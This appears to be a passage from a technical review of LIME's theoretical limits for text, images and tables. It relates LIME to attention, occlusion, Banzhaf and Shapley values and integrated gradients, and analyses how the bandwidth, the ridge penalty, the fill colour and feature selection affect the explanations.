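In the other case, every token has the same score. The model then returns that score whatever the text, so LIME's coefficients must all be zero. But the theorem gives a word a nonzero coefficient whenever it attracts more or less attention than the unknown token. Attention adds up to one, so replacing a word also changes the attention on every other token. The proof drops this change because it is tiny for each token, but over the whole window it adds up to an effect as large as the coefficient itself. A first-order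 calculation that keeps it gives

$$\beta_j\approx\frac1K\sum_{\text{heads}}\Big(\alpha_t(s_t-\bar s)-\alpha_{h,t}(s_{h,t}-\bar s)\Big),$$

where $\bar s$ is the head's output on the original text. This passes both checks. The paper's own formula for the model's gradient contains a similar subtraction.

The corrected formula still supports the paper's main argument, that LIME provides information that attention weights lack. Attention weights are always positive, so they don't distinguish a word that raised the score from one that lowered it, and they don't reflect what the final layer does with the word. In the paper's example review, average and maximum attention are both highest on "popular". LIME and the other explainers give "questionable" a large weight, but only LIME and one other method make it negative. The corrected formula contradicts Lopardo and colleagues' claim that attention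 on a token with a score of zero has no influence on LIME's coefficient. Such a token pulls the average towards zero, just as a filler word dilutes a TF-IDF vector.

The experiments used IMDb film reviews and a window of 256 tokens. In the paper's example, a negative review of 99 tokens, 71 of them distinct, five runs of LIME agreed well with the uncorrected formula. Over the whole test set, the distance between LIME's coefficient vector and the formula averaged 0.808, but this is hard to judge without knowing the vectors' typical length. The missing term matters least for words with scores far from the average, which are also the words that stand out in a plot. When words that attract more attention than the unknown token fill much of a text's window, replacing some of them raises the attention on the rest, so a constant above 1 may fit better in practice.

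### From one layer to language models

The theorem covers a model that has no skip connections or nonlinear activation functions such as ReLU. The model also lets empty positions receive attention, which most practical transformers prevent. Lopardo and colleagues expect skip connections to be easy to add because they are linear. With several layers, approximation errors could accumulate, and the paper has no formula for that case.

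It does report an experiment on a classifier with six layers, six heads and 82.22% accuracy. For one negative review, the correlation between LIME's coefficients and the average attention in the first layer was −0.424, or 0.672 when the coefficients' signs were ignored. This suggests that words with high first-layer attention tended to matter in that review, but one document is little evidence about transformers in general.

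No closed form for a multi-layer language model seems to have appeared since. Recent work has changed LIME's samples, because random deletions leave broken sentences unlike the model's usual input. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to generate fluent variants of the text. The α coefficients do not apply to these variants, because the samples' distribution depends on the model that generates them. Generating variants also takes more computation than deleting words. *LIME-LLM* tests the method on 150 texts and does not yet cover generative models.

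*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to whole sentences as a baseline for explaining the outputs of large language models. If LIME deletes sentences by the rule it normally uses for words, Proposition 2 still holds, with $d$ as the number of sentences, for any model that returns a bounded number. With only six sentences, however, terms of order $1/d$ are not negligible, so one would have to use the exact formula instead of the long-text approximations.

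## Images: what switching off superpixels measures

LIME for images switches each superpixel on or off independently, with equal probability, which avoids most of the dependence between deletions that complicates the formula for text. Each coefficient is close to a difference of two averages, as it is for tables. Garreau and Mardaoui derived the limit explanation for images and used it to connect LIME with integrated gradients, a method for explaining neural networks.

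### The closed form

The limit for superpixel $j$ has the same form as the limit for a word:

$$\beta_j^f=\frac1{c_d}\Big(\sigma_1\,\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]+\sigma_2\,\mathbb E[\pi z_jf(x)]+\sigma_3\sum_{k\ne j}\mathbb E[\pi z_kf(x)]\Big).$$

The constants $c_d$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend on the α coefficients exactly as before, but the α coefficients have new values. As for text, $\alpha_m$ is the average weight of a sample, counted as zero if any of $m$ given superpixels is off. (The paper loosely describes it as the probability that exactly $m$ superpixels are on.) With $d$ fair coins,

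$$\alpha_m=\frac1{2^d}\sum_{s=0}^{d}\binom{d-m}{s}\,\psi\!\left(\frac sd\right),$$

where $\psi$ is the cosine weight and $s$ the number of superpixels that are off.

Without weighting, $\alpha_m=1/2^m$, compared with about $1/(m+1)$ for a long text. Two given superpixels are both on with probability 1/4, the square of 1/2, as independence requires. Inserting these values gives $c_d=1/4$, $\sigma_1=-1/2$, $\sigma_2=1$ and $\sigma_3=0$. The terms for the other superpixels drop out, leaving

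$$\beta_j^f=2\big(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f(x)]\big)=\mathbb E[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f(x)\mid z_j=0].$$

The paper gives the first expression. The second follows because each superpixel is on half the time, so the overall average is midway between the two conditional averages. Without weighting, the coefficient is therefore the model's average output with the superpixel on minus its average output with the superpixel off.

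### Why the default is close to no weighting

With 100 superpixels, 73% of the samples have between 45 and 55 switched off. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, their weights fall from 0.59 with 45 off to 0.42 with 55 off. Near 50, switching off one more superpixel lowers a sample's weight by about 3%.

The tabular weights apply a constant factor for each changed feature, so we can describe the effect of weighting by a keep probability $q$. For images, $q$ is the weighted probability that a superpixel is on, which is 0.508 at the default bandwidth and 0.5 without weighting. Text LIME uses the same weights and bandwidth, but a weighted sample keeps about 70% of the words because the number of deletions varies much more, which gives the weights a larger effect.

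*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) compares the samples to a shell around the instance, with almost none close to it.

The table shows how small the bandwidth must be to change this for 100 superpixels. The last column gives the coefficient of each of two superpixels for a model that returns 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise.

| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Average share of superpixels on, after weighting | Coefficient of each of the two patches |
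|---|---|---|
| no weighting | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 (default) | 51% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 63% | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 81% | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.92 |
| 0.002 | 99% | 1.00 |

### A very small bandwidth gives occlusion

*Occlusion* is an older and simpler way to explain an image classifier. It covers one patch, leaves the rest of the image intact and records how much the output falls. Image LIME converges to occlusion as the bandwidth goes to zero, if there is no ridge penalty and the number of samples goes to infinity first.

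To see this, note that every on/off pattern has the same probability, $1/2^d$. The limit explanation therefore minimises the sum of $\psi(s/d)\,(f-g)^2$ over all patterns, where $g$ is the surrogate. Let $\xi^{-j}$ be the image with only superpixel $j$ replaced. The intact image and the $d$ images $\xi^{-j}$ give $d+1$ equations,

$$\beta_0+\sum_{k}\beta_k=f(\xi),\qquad \beta_0+\sum_{k\ne j}\beta_k=f(\xi^{-j}),$$

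for $d+1$ unknowns. Subtracting the second from the first gives the only solution,

$$\beta_j=f(\xi)-f(\xi^{-j}).$$

This surrogate makes errors only on patterns with at least two superpixels off, so its total weighted error is at most $C\psi(2/d)$, where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on the bandwidth. LIME's surrogate minimizes the total weighted error, so the same bound applies to it. Each of the $d+1$ images above has weight at least $\psi(1/d)$, so LIME's squared error on any of them is at most $C\psi(2/d)/\psi(1/d)$. This ratio goes to zero with the bandwidth, because $\psi(2/d)$ shrinks exponentially faster than $\psi(1/d)$. In the limit, LIME's surrogate satisfies all $d+1$ equations, and its coefficients are the occlusion values.

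*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many explainers into one framework, obtains the same values from a different weighting, which is nonzero only for images with at most one feature removed.

Sampling can't reach this limit in practice. With 100 superpixels, only about one sample in $10^{28}$ has at most one superpixel off. A user who wants occlusion values is better off computing them directly, which takes 101 queries.

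### Banzhaf and Shapley values

In the large-bandwidth limit, where the samples are unweighted, image LIME computes *Banzhaf values*, an older concept from game theory. A *cooperative game* assigns a value to every group of players. Here, the players are the superpixels, and the value of a group is the model's output when only that group is on. The Banzhaf value of a player is the average amount by which adding that player raises the value of a group, taken over all groups of the other players with equal weight. This equals the difference of averages above.

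According to *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010), Hammer and Holzman showed in 1992 that the Banzhaf values are the linear coefficients of the least-squares fit to a game. This holds for any game, which *Explaining by Removing* proves by showing that the derivatives of the squared error are zero at the Banzhaf values. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) describes Hammer and Holzman's result as limited to games with values 0 and 1 in which adding a player never lowers the value.

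Marichal and Mathonet also study a weighted version, in which each player joins the group independently with some probability. If that probability is $q$ for everyone, the value of player $j$ is

$$D_j(q)=\sum_{S}q^{|S|}(1-q)^{d-1-|S|}\,\big(f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\big),$$

where $S$ runs over the groups without $j$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output with only $S$ on. The tabular coefficient has this form too, with the average output for each set of matching features in place of $f(S)$. For images, no weighting gives $D_j(1/2)$, the default gives roughly $D_j(0.508)$, and occlusion is $D_j(1)$.

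The *Shapley value* is the average of $D_j(q)$ over all $q$ between 0 and 1. Rashid and colleagues take this form from Owen's 1972 work. The average gives nearly empty and nearly complete images the same weight as half-complete ones. If a model needs $k$ particular superpixels together, then $D_j(q)=q^{k-1}$ for each of them. This equals $1/2^{k-1}$ at $q=1/2$, and its average over all $q$ is $1/k$.

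| Superpixels needed together | LIME, no weighting (Banzhaf) | LIME, default bandwidth, $d=100$ | Shapley | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1 |

LIME's coefficients shrink quickly because an image with about half its patches switched off rarely contains every patch the model needs. If eight patches are necessary, only about four of 1,000 samples contain all eight. Occlusion is weak in the opposite case, where any one of several patches is enough. If a network can recognise a lion from either its face or its mane alone, occlusion gives both patches zero, because covering one leaves the other. The Banzhaf and Shapley values are 1/2 for each patch.

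Unlike Shapley values, LIME's coefficients need not add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the intact image and the fully replaced one. For the model that needs $k$ superpixels, the unweighted surrogate's value at the instance is $(k+1)/2^k$, which is 0.75 for two superpixels and 0.5 for three, while the model returns 1. Image LIME therefore lacks local accuracy, like tabular LIME.

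To get Shapley values from the regression, we have to change the weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* shows that a sample with $k$ superpixels on needs the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom dk\,k\,(d-k)},$$

again without a penalty. The weight is infinite when all superpixels are on or all are off, which forces the surrogate to match the model on both of those images. Kernel SHAP uses these weights.

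Rashid and colleagues point out that LIME takes most of its samples where the Shapley formula gives each one the least weight. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of LIME's samples have between 40 and 60 superpixels on. The patterns in that range together carry only 8% of the weight in the Kernel SHAP regression, not counting the two images with infinite weight. Han and colleagues note that reweighting coin-toss samples can, in principle, give Kernel SHAP. In practice, with this many superpixels, the samples with the largest weights would never appear.

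Rashid and colleagues propose drawing the number of active superpixels uniformly instead, then multiplying each sample's weight by a factor that corrects for the change. The correction leaves the limit explanation unchanged, so any benefit they report must come from having a finite number of samples. The correction also has a drawback with finite samples, because it gives the extra samples almost no weight. With 100 superpixels, 1,000 such samples carry about as much information as fewer than 200 equally weighted ones. Without the correction, both the sampling and the limit explanation would resemble those of text LIME.

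Unweighted LIME also ranks patches in the same order as RISE if both methods use the same patches and fill colour and keep each patch with probability 1/2. RISE scores a patch by the model's average output when that patch is on. *Explaining by Removing* observes that RISE resembles the Banzhaf value but ignores the samples in which the patch is off. Ignoring them does not change the order here, because the RISE score is the overall average output plus half of LIME's coefficient.

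### Shape detectors

Garreau and Mardaoui first tested the formula on shape detectors, which return 1 when every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold. If LIME makes switched-off superpixels black and the detector returns 1 on the original image, it returns 1 on a sample exactly when every superpixel that contains part of the shape is on.

If one superpixel contains the whole shape, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0, whatever the bandwidth. If the shape touches $k$ superpixels, each of them gets about $1/2^{k-1}$ at a large bandwidth, and the others get nearly 0.

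The split does not depend on how much of the shape each superpixel contains. If 99 of the shape's 100 pixels lie in one superpixel and the last lies in its neighbour, each superpixel gets 1/2. This is reasonable for a detector that needs every pixel, but it makes the heatmap depend on where the segmentation algorithm draws its boundaries.

With no weighting and a single fill colour, when two superpixels merge, the coefficient of the merged patch is exactly the sum of the two old ones. This property of the Banzhaf value is called *2-efficiency*. The coefficients of the other patches can still change. For example, if a shape touches three superpixels, each has a coefficient of 1/4. After two of them merge, the merged patch has a coefficient of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, but the third superpixel's coefficient also rises from 1/4 to 1/2, because the detector now needs only two patches to be on.

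If the detector doesn't find the shape in the original image, all the coefficients are zero with a black fill, since blackening patches can't light up a dark pixel. Filling with the mean colour can. Suppose the detector checks a single pixel, which is dark but lies in a mostly bright patch. The model returns 0 for the original image and 1 whenever LIME replaces that patch with its bright mean colour, so the patch gets a coefficient of −1. The paper's main result rules out such cases by assumption, and its appendix covers them. (The coefficient formulas printed in the appendix contain misprints, including a $\sigma_2$ where $\sigma_3$ belongs.)

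### Linear models

Let $f(x)=\sum_u\lambda_ux_u$, where $u$ runs over the pixels, and let $J_j$ be the set of pixels in superpixel $j$. A switched-on patch contributes $\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\xi_u$ to the output, and a switched-off patch contributes $\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\bar\xi_u$. The model's output on a sample is therefore

$$f(x)=f(\bar\xi)+\sum_{j=1}^{d}z_j\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),$$

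which is linear in $z$. Unpenalised least squares recovers such a function exactly, so at every bandwidth

$$\beta_j^f=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u).$$

The intercept is $f(\bar\xi)$, the output for the fully replaced image, and the surrogate's value at the instance is $f(\xi)$. Linear image models thus avoid the distortions that binning causes in tables. The coefficient multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and its replacement, so it isn't the model's slope. Garreau and Mardaoui illustrate this with a linear model whose slopes increase towards the lower right corner of an image of a handwritten digit. One superpixel there is entirely black, so with a black fill its coefficient is zero even though its slopes are large.

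### Integrated gradients

Few image classifiers are linear, but one could approximate a smooth network by a linear function and apply the same formula. The gradient at the instance is a poor choice for this approximation because, when a network is very confident, its output hardly changes near the instance and the gradient can be almost zero. Garreau and Mardaoui show this for InceptionV3, a large image classifier, by plotting its predictions as the original image fades into the replacement image.

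*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along the whole fade. (SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but at noisy copies of the image.) The value for pixel $u$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_u=(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\big(\bar\xi+t(\xi-\bar\xi)\big)\,dt .$$

For a linear model the gradient is $\lambda_u$ everywhere, so $\mathrm{IG}_u=\lambda_u(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)$. Adding this up over a superpixel gives exactly LIME's coefficient.

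With no weighting, the agreement extends to quadratic models. Garreau and Mardaoui left polynomials to future work, but the quadratic case is short. Let each $z_j$ vary continuously from 0 (replaced) to 1 (intact). A quadratic model then has the form

$$F(z)=c+\sum_ja_jz_j+\sum_jb_jz_j^2+\sum_{j<k}b_{jk}z_jz_k .$$

LIME's coefficient for superpixel $j$ is the average change in the output when $z_j$ switches from 0 to 1 and each of the other superpixels is on half the time, which equals $a_j+b_j+\frac12\sum_{k\ne j}b_{jk}$. Integrated gradients gives the same result by setting all the $z_k$ equal to $t$ and integrating the derivative $a_j+2b_jt+t\sum_{k\ne j}b_{jk}$ over $t$ from 0 to 1.

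The two methods differ when three patches interact. For $F=z_1z_2z_3$, integrated gradients gives each patch $\int_0^1t^2\,dt=1/3$, which is the Shapley value, and LIME gives 1/4. They also differ for models with jumps, such as a random forest or a shape detector, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients returns zero for every patch of these models, while LIME can still find the important ones.

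Garreau and Mardaoui tested the connection on neural networks. They ran LIME on 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories. For each image, they also summed integrated gradients over the same superpixels, approximating the integral with 20 steps. They did the same with 1,000 larger pictures from the 2017 ImageNet recognition challenge and three pretrained networks. They compared the superpixels with the largest positive values under each method using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

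| Network | Images | Layers | Agreement of top 5 | Agreement of top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Medium convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Deeper convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet challenge | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
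| InceptionV3 | ImageNet challenge | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An index of 0.35 for two lists of five means that they typically share two or three superpixels. The images had 60 superpixels on average, and for that number the paper gives chance agreement as 0.05 for the top five and 0.06 for the top ten. The second figure should be about 0.09, but all the results are still well above chance. When the lists differed, their superpixels were often close together in the image.

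The agreement falls as the networks get deeper. Parameter count alone doesn't explain this, because the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network has only about half as many parameters as the 4-layer one. Deeper networks may combine more patches at once, and the two methods differ on such combinations even for polynomials. The lower scores on ImageNet could also come from the larger images, since the paper didn't test the same network on both image sizes.

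In the experiment, LIME and summed integrated gradients often picked out the same patches but gave them quite different values. The experiment did not test which explanation was better. Someone with access to the network's gradients can use summed integrated gradients to approximate LIME with less computation, since they need 20 gradient computations instead of 1,000 queries. Later studies that repeat the comparison on newer networks, such as vision transformers, are hard to find.

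### What the fill colour does

If a patch already looks like its replacement, switching it off doesn't change the image, so its coefficient is zero however much the model relies on it. For example, a panda's black ears get a coefficient of zero when the fill is black, and so does any patch of uniform colour under the default fill, which is the patch's mean colour. The coefficient is exactly zero when the samples are unweighted, but the default weights can add an amount too small to notice.

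The default fill can even make every coefficient zero for a model that uses the whole image. Suppose a model returns the average brightness of an image. Replacing a patch with its mean colour leaves that average unchanged, so the model gives the same output on every sample and all the coefficients are zero. With a black fill, each patch's coefficient equals its contribution to the average. More generally, if a linear model has the same slope for all the pixels in a patch, the default fill gives that patch a coefficient of zero.

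Shape detectors have the same problem. If the shape lies in a uniformly bright patch, the patch stays bright when LIME fills it with its mean colour. The detector still fires, so LIME gives the one patch that matters a coefficient of zero.

Rashid and colleagues show a milder version with a real network, the widely used classifier ResNet50. It recognised a picture of an indigo bunting with 99% confidence. When LIME blackened superpixels, the network's outputs spread over the whole range from low to high. When LIME filled them with mean colours instead, most outputs stayed high, which left the regression little variation to explain. For a picture of a hyena, again using mean colours, the coefficients became smaller and more uniform as the number of superpixels rose from 50 to 200. They attribute this to the outputs varying less and less between samples.

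Black patches have their own drawback, because they make the samples look unlike any photograph, and the network's response to them may say little about how it treats real images. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) therefore proposed LIME-G, which fills the missing patches with content from a generative model. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) pursues the same idea with photorealistic fills. (It sets $z=1$ for a masked patch, which reverses the sign of every coefficient relative to the formulas here.)

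Much of the theory still holds after this change. The closed form only requires LIME to switch patches off by the same coin tosses and weight the samples in the same way, so with no weighting the coefficients are still Banzhaf values, now for a game in which absent patches have generated content. The formula for linear models no longer applies, because the content generated for one patch depends on which others are visible. Switching off a patch can therefore change the pixels in its neighbours too, and a patch whose pixels the model doesn't use can get a nonzero coefficient because it affects what is generated elsewhere.

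A zero coefficient is therefore not enough to conclude that the model ignores a patch. A user can run LIME with two very different fill colours and check whether the coefficient stays at zero. Unlike changing the bandwidth, this requires querying the model on a new set of images.

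## Ridge penalty, finite samples and feature selection in the default code

Garreau and von Luxburg write that every tabular coefficient goes to zero as $\nu\to0$, but their formula for linear models, $\beta_j^f=a_jv_j$, doesn't depend on $\nu$. The algebra supports the formula, because in the general expression for $\beta_j^f$, the expected value $\mathbb E[\pi(pc\,z_j-1)f(x)]$ and its divisor $pc-1$ go to zero at the same rate, since both contain the factor $e^{-1/2\nu^2}$. The difference between the instance's cell and its neighbours remains, and it is generally not zero.

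Garreau and von Luxburg's plot for the Wine data shows coefficients reaching zero near $\nu=0$, but those runs used 1,000 samples and the default penalty $\lambda=1$, while the theorem assumes no penalty.

### How much the penalty takes away

After weighting, the interpretable features of a table are uncorrelated, and each has variance $q(1-q)$. If we replace the sample averages by their expected values, the ridge regression splits into one equation per feature, with the solution

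$$\beta_j=\frac{N}{N+\lambda}\,\beta_j^f,\qquad N=n\,c^d\,q(1-q).$$

Here $nc^d$ is the expected total weight of the samples. The formula leaves out the row for the instance itself, which always has weight 1. That row moves all the coefficients by the same amount, so the penalty multiplies the differences between them by exactly $N/(N+\lambda)$. This row alone couldn't determine any coefficient, because the intercept can match it without them.

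The table below uses ten features, four bins, 5,000 samples and $\lambda=1$. The last column gives the gap between a feature that the model ignores and the uniform feature with slope 1, whose limit is 10 in the top bin.

| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Total weight of the samples | Share of the gap that remains | Gap, with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 2,590 | 99.8% | 9.98 |
| 1 | 151 | 97% | 9.7 |
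| 0.7 | 7.3 | 64% | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3% | 0.29 |
| 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.07% | 0.007 |

The ridge penalty is harmless at the default bandwidth. At bandwidths below about 0.7, the total weight of the samples is so small that the penalty outweighs the error in fitting the model's outputs, and the coefficients stay near zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg tested the penalty on a linear model with $\nu=10$ and 5,000 samples, running LIME 100 times for each of three values of $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=1$ instead of 0 made almost no difference. With $\lambda=1000$, the coefficients shrank towards zero, and the theoretical values gave only an upper envelope. These results agree with the formula. For ten features, $N$ is about 900, so a penalty of 1 removes 0.1% of a coefficient and a penalty of 1,000 removes slightly more than half.

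They conclude that the penalty matters once $\lambda$ is of the same order as $n$, and note that it also matters at small bandwidths. The formula covers both cases, because $\lambda$ should be compared with $N$. It also weakens one of their reasons for recommending large bandwidths, which is to avoid the region where coefficients vanish. A user can instead prevent this by removing the penalty. According to LIME's API reference, the `model_regressor` argument accepts another regression model in place of ridge, such as ordinary least squares.

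### The order of the limits

Even without the penalty, 5,000 samples don't give the small-bandwidth limit. With ten features and four bins per feature, only about 17 of the 5,000 samples in a typical run differ from the instance in at most three features. As $\nu$ goes to zero with the samples held fixed, the instance and those few nearby samples determine the intercept and all ten coefficients, so the result depends on which samples LIME drew.

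So there are three different answers to what happens at a very small bandwidth:

- If $n$ goes to infinity first, the coefficients approach differences between neighbouring cells.
- If $n$ is fixed and there is a penalty, they go to zero.
- If $n$ is fixed and there is no penalty, they approach values that change from run to run.

With $\lambda=1$ and $\nu=0.37$, it would take about 67 million samples to keep 90% of each gap.

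### The same weights, images and text

Image LIME is even more sensitive, because nearly all its samples have about half their patches off. If exactly half were off in each of 1,000 samples, their total weight would be about 500 at $\nu=0.25$, 14 at $\nu=0.1$ and less than 0.0001 at $\nu=0.05$. In practice, the number of patches off varies a little between samples, and those with fewer patches off raise the total.

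| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Total weight, exactly half off | Expected total weight, 100 superpixels | Share of each gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (default) | 500 | 500 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | 0.1% |

At $\nu=0.05$, the penalty shrinks an image explanation almost to nothing, but it shrinks the gaps for a review with 29 distinct words by only about 2%. Text LIME uses the same weights, but one in 29 of its samples is missing only one word, and these samples keep a high weight. Even at $\nu=0.01$, more than half of each gap remains for the review. Mardaoui and Garreau justify treating $\lambda$ as zero by comparing the number of samples with the number of words. That comparison works for text at ordinary bandwidths, but for images it would not account for the loss of total weight.

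### Moving the weights into the sampling

Tan and colleagues attribute much of LIME's instability to small weights. They argue that when the weights are tiny, the penalty dominates the regression and the explanation is close to zero, so random differences between runs determine which patches rank highest. In one of their examples, the sets of most important patches from two runs with 16,384 samples each had a Jaccard index below 0.4.

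Their example of the weights has 20 patches and a bandwidth of 0.25, the package's default number for images. By their formula, a sample with half its patches off has weight $e^{-160}$, about $10^{-70}$, and even a sample with one patch off has only about $10^{-7}$. These weights come from the Euclidean distance, which they set explicitly in their experiments. The package's default for images is the cosine distance, under which a half-complete image has weight 0.50. (The package's kernel also has a 2 in the denominator that theirs lacks, but this only halves the exponents.)

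Their results at 0.25 therefore don't describe LIME with its default settings. The closest match to those settings is their bandwidth of 5, which gives an image with 20 of its 40 patches removed a weight of 0.45. At that bandwidth, they found that removing the weights or the penalty hardly changed the stability.

Their remedy, *GLIME-Binomial*, builds the weights into the sampling. For the Euclidean distance, this means keeping each patch independently with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is their bandwidth. Tan and colleagues prove that, for an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the following sample sizes are enough, up to constants:

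$$\text{LIME: }\;\frac{d^9\,2^{8d}e^{8/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta},\qquad \text{GLIME-Binomial: }\;\frac{d^5e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta}.$$

With 20 patches and $\sigma=0.25$, the first sample size is about $10^{81}$ times the second. The GLIME paper concludes that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster. But both sizes are sufficient sizes from worst-case proofs, so their ratio doesn't show how many more samples LIME needs. The ridge formula gives a direct estimate. To keep the same share of each gap at a fixed $\lambda$, LIME needs about $2^d$ times as many samples as GLIME-Binomial, or about a million times as many for 20 patches. This advantage is much smaller than the ratio from the proofs, but still exponential in $d$.

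In the GLIME experiments at $\sigma=0.25$, LIME's Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400. It is hard to see this stability as an advantage. By the paper's formula, each patch is off with probability $10^{-7}$, so 1,024 samples of an image with 100 patches would contain about 0.01 switched-off patches in total. If no patch is off in any sample, the regression cannot estimate the patches' effects, and every run gives the same uninformative answer.

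The results at $\sigma=5$ are more useful. GLIME-Binomial then keeps each patch with probability 0.51, almost the same as default image LIME after weighting. Its Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was 0.49 with 128 samples and 0.66 with 1,024. At 0.66, two runs share about 16 of their 20 patches. Since neither the penalty nor the weights matter much at this setting, ordinary sampling noise must cause most of the disagreement between runs.

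Tan and colleagues also ran LIME without its penalty at small bandwidths. This improved stability, but not substantially, because a few samples still carried nearly all the weight. Changing the sampling fixes both problems. For a table, one would put each feature in the instance's bin with probability $q$ and otherwise in one of the other bins, and leave the samples unweighted. With ten features and $\nu=0.37$, 5,000 such samples keep 99.7% of each gap, compared with 0.07% under LIME's sampler.

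### When more samples don't help

Taking more samples reduces the noise in an explanation, but it can't improve the limit it converges to. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with two explainers that must satisfy a constraint LIME doesn't impose, on four tabular benchmarks with ten instances each. LIME's error stayed flat as the number of samples rose. On two benchmarks, Adult and COMPAS, it was no better with 100,000 samples than with 500. The other two explainers had a lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

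The error measure comes from the same paper, so it favours methods designed for it. Still, one would expect a flat curve if most of LIME's error lies in the limit explanation. The paper's sample-size guarantee for its own method is also far too conservative. It requires about $10^{11}$ samples for Adult, but about 1,000 are enough in practice.

Other work tries to choose the samples or their number more carefully. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes S-LIME as estimating how many samples a stable explanation needs. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) proposes EAGLE, which favours samples that are close to the instance and informative about the surrogate's uncertain coefficients. EAGLE has a sample-size guarantee, but the closed forms for LIME don't automatically apply to it because they assume that samples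 are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

### Feature selection

For tables and text, the software by default uses a preliminary regression to pick the ten features it shows. If a user asks for six or fewer, it instead uses *forward selection*, which repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit. The theoretical papers leave out both methods.

For tabular data, this omission makes little difference in the limit. The weighted features are independent, so dropping some of them changes the intercept but not the other features' coefficients. If all the features have the same number of equal bins, both selection methods also choose the same features, those whose coefficients have the largest limits in absolute value.

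With a finite number of samples, selection makes noise look more important. Suppose a table has 50 columns and the model uses five of them. If the chart shows ten features, the other five will be whichever unused features have the largest random coefficients, typically about 1.6 to 2.5 standard errors in size. The result that unused features get zero still holds in the limit, but the chart omits the 40 unused columns whose coefficients came out closer to zero. Running LIME again helps reveal the noise, because different unused features are likely to appear.

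For text, selection changes the limit itself. A sample that keeps one word tends to keep others too, so the words that remain in the regression partly stand in for those that LIME dropped. If it keeps $k$ words of a long text, each one's coefficient changes by

$$\frac{\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}\times(\text{sum of the dropped coefficients}),$$

where $\rho\approx0.20$ is the difference between the probabilities 0.76 and 0.56 that "pizza" survives with and without "good". The multiplier is 0.07 for ten words and 0.10 for six.

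This can matter even when each dropped coefficient is tiny. Take a long review in which ten words contribute equally to a linear TF-IDF score and all the others are filler. Without selection, each of the ten words has a coefficient of 0.131 times the score, and the filler words have small negative coefficients that add up to about −0.66 times the score. Once LIME drops the filler words, the coefficient of each of the ten words falls by about a third, to 0.084 times the score. Selection shifts all the remaining coefficients by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same, but their sizes change and one close to zero can change sign.

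Image LIME keeps every superpixel in the regression. But by default, the function that draws the explanation shows only five superpixels, all with positive coefficients. A superpixel that strongly lowers the class probability doesn't appear unless the user changes these settings.

When a user turns off binning for tabular data, the software selects features by the absolute value of the product of each feature's coefficient and its standardised value in the instance. A feature at its training mean has a standardised value of zero, so it ranks last however steep its slope. For a linear model, the selected coefficients still equal slope times standard deviation, but which features are selected depends on the instance.

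### Categorical columns and tied values

LIME draws categories as often as they occur in the training data. If a share $w$ of the rows has the instance's category, the keep probability becomes

$$q_j=\frac{w}{w+(1-w)e^{-1/2\nu^2}}.$$

The coefficient is still $A_j-B_j$, with the other categories in $B_j$ weighted by their frequency. Unused columns still get a coefficient of zero in the limit, and the bandwidth has no effect on additive models. These results also hold for numerical columns whose tied values produce bins of unequal size.

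Coefficients for rare categories are noisier, and the ridge penalty shrinks them more. With ten columns and default settings, it shrinks the coefficient by about 3% for a category found in 1% of the rows, and by about a quarter for one found in 0.1%. The rarer category appears in only about five of the 5,000 samples.

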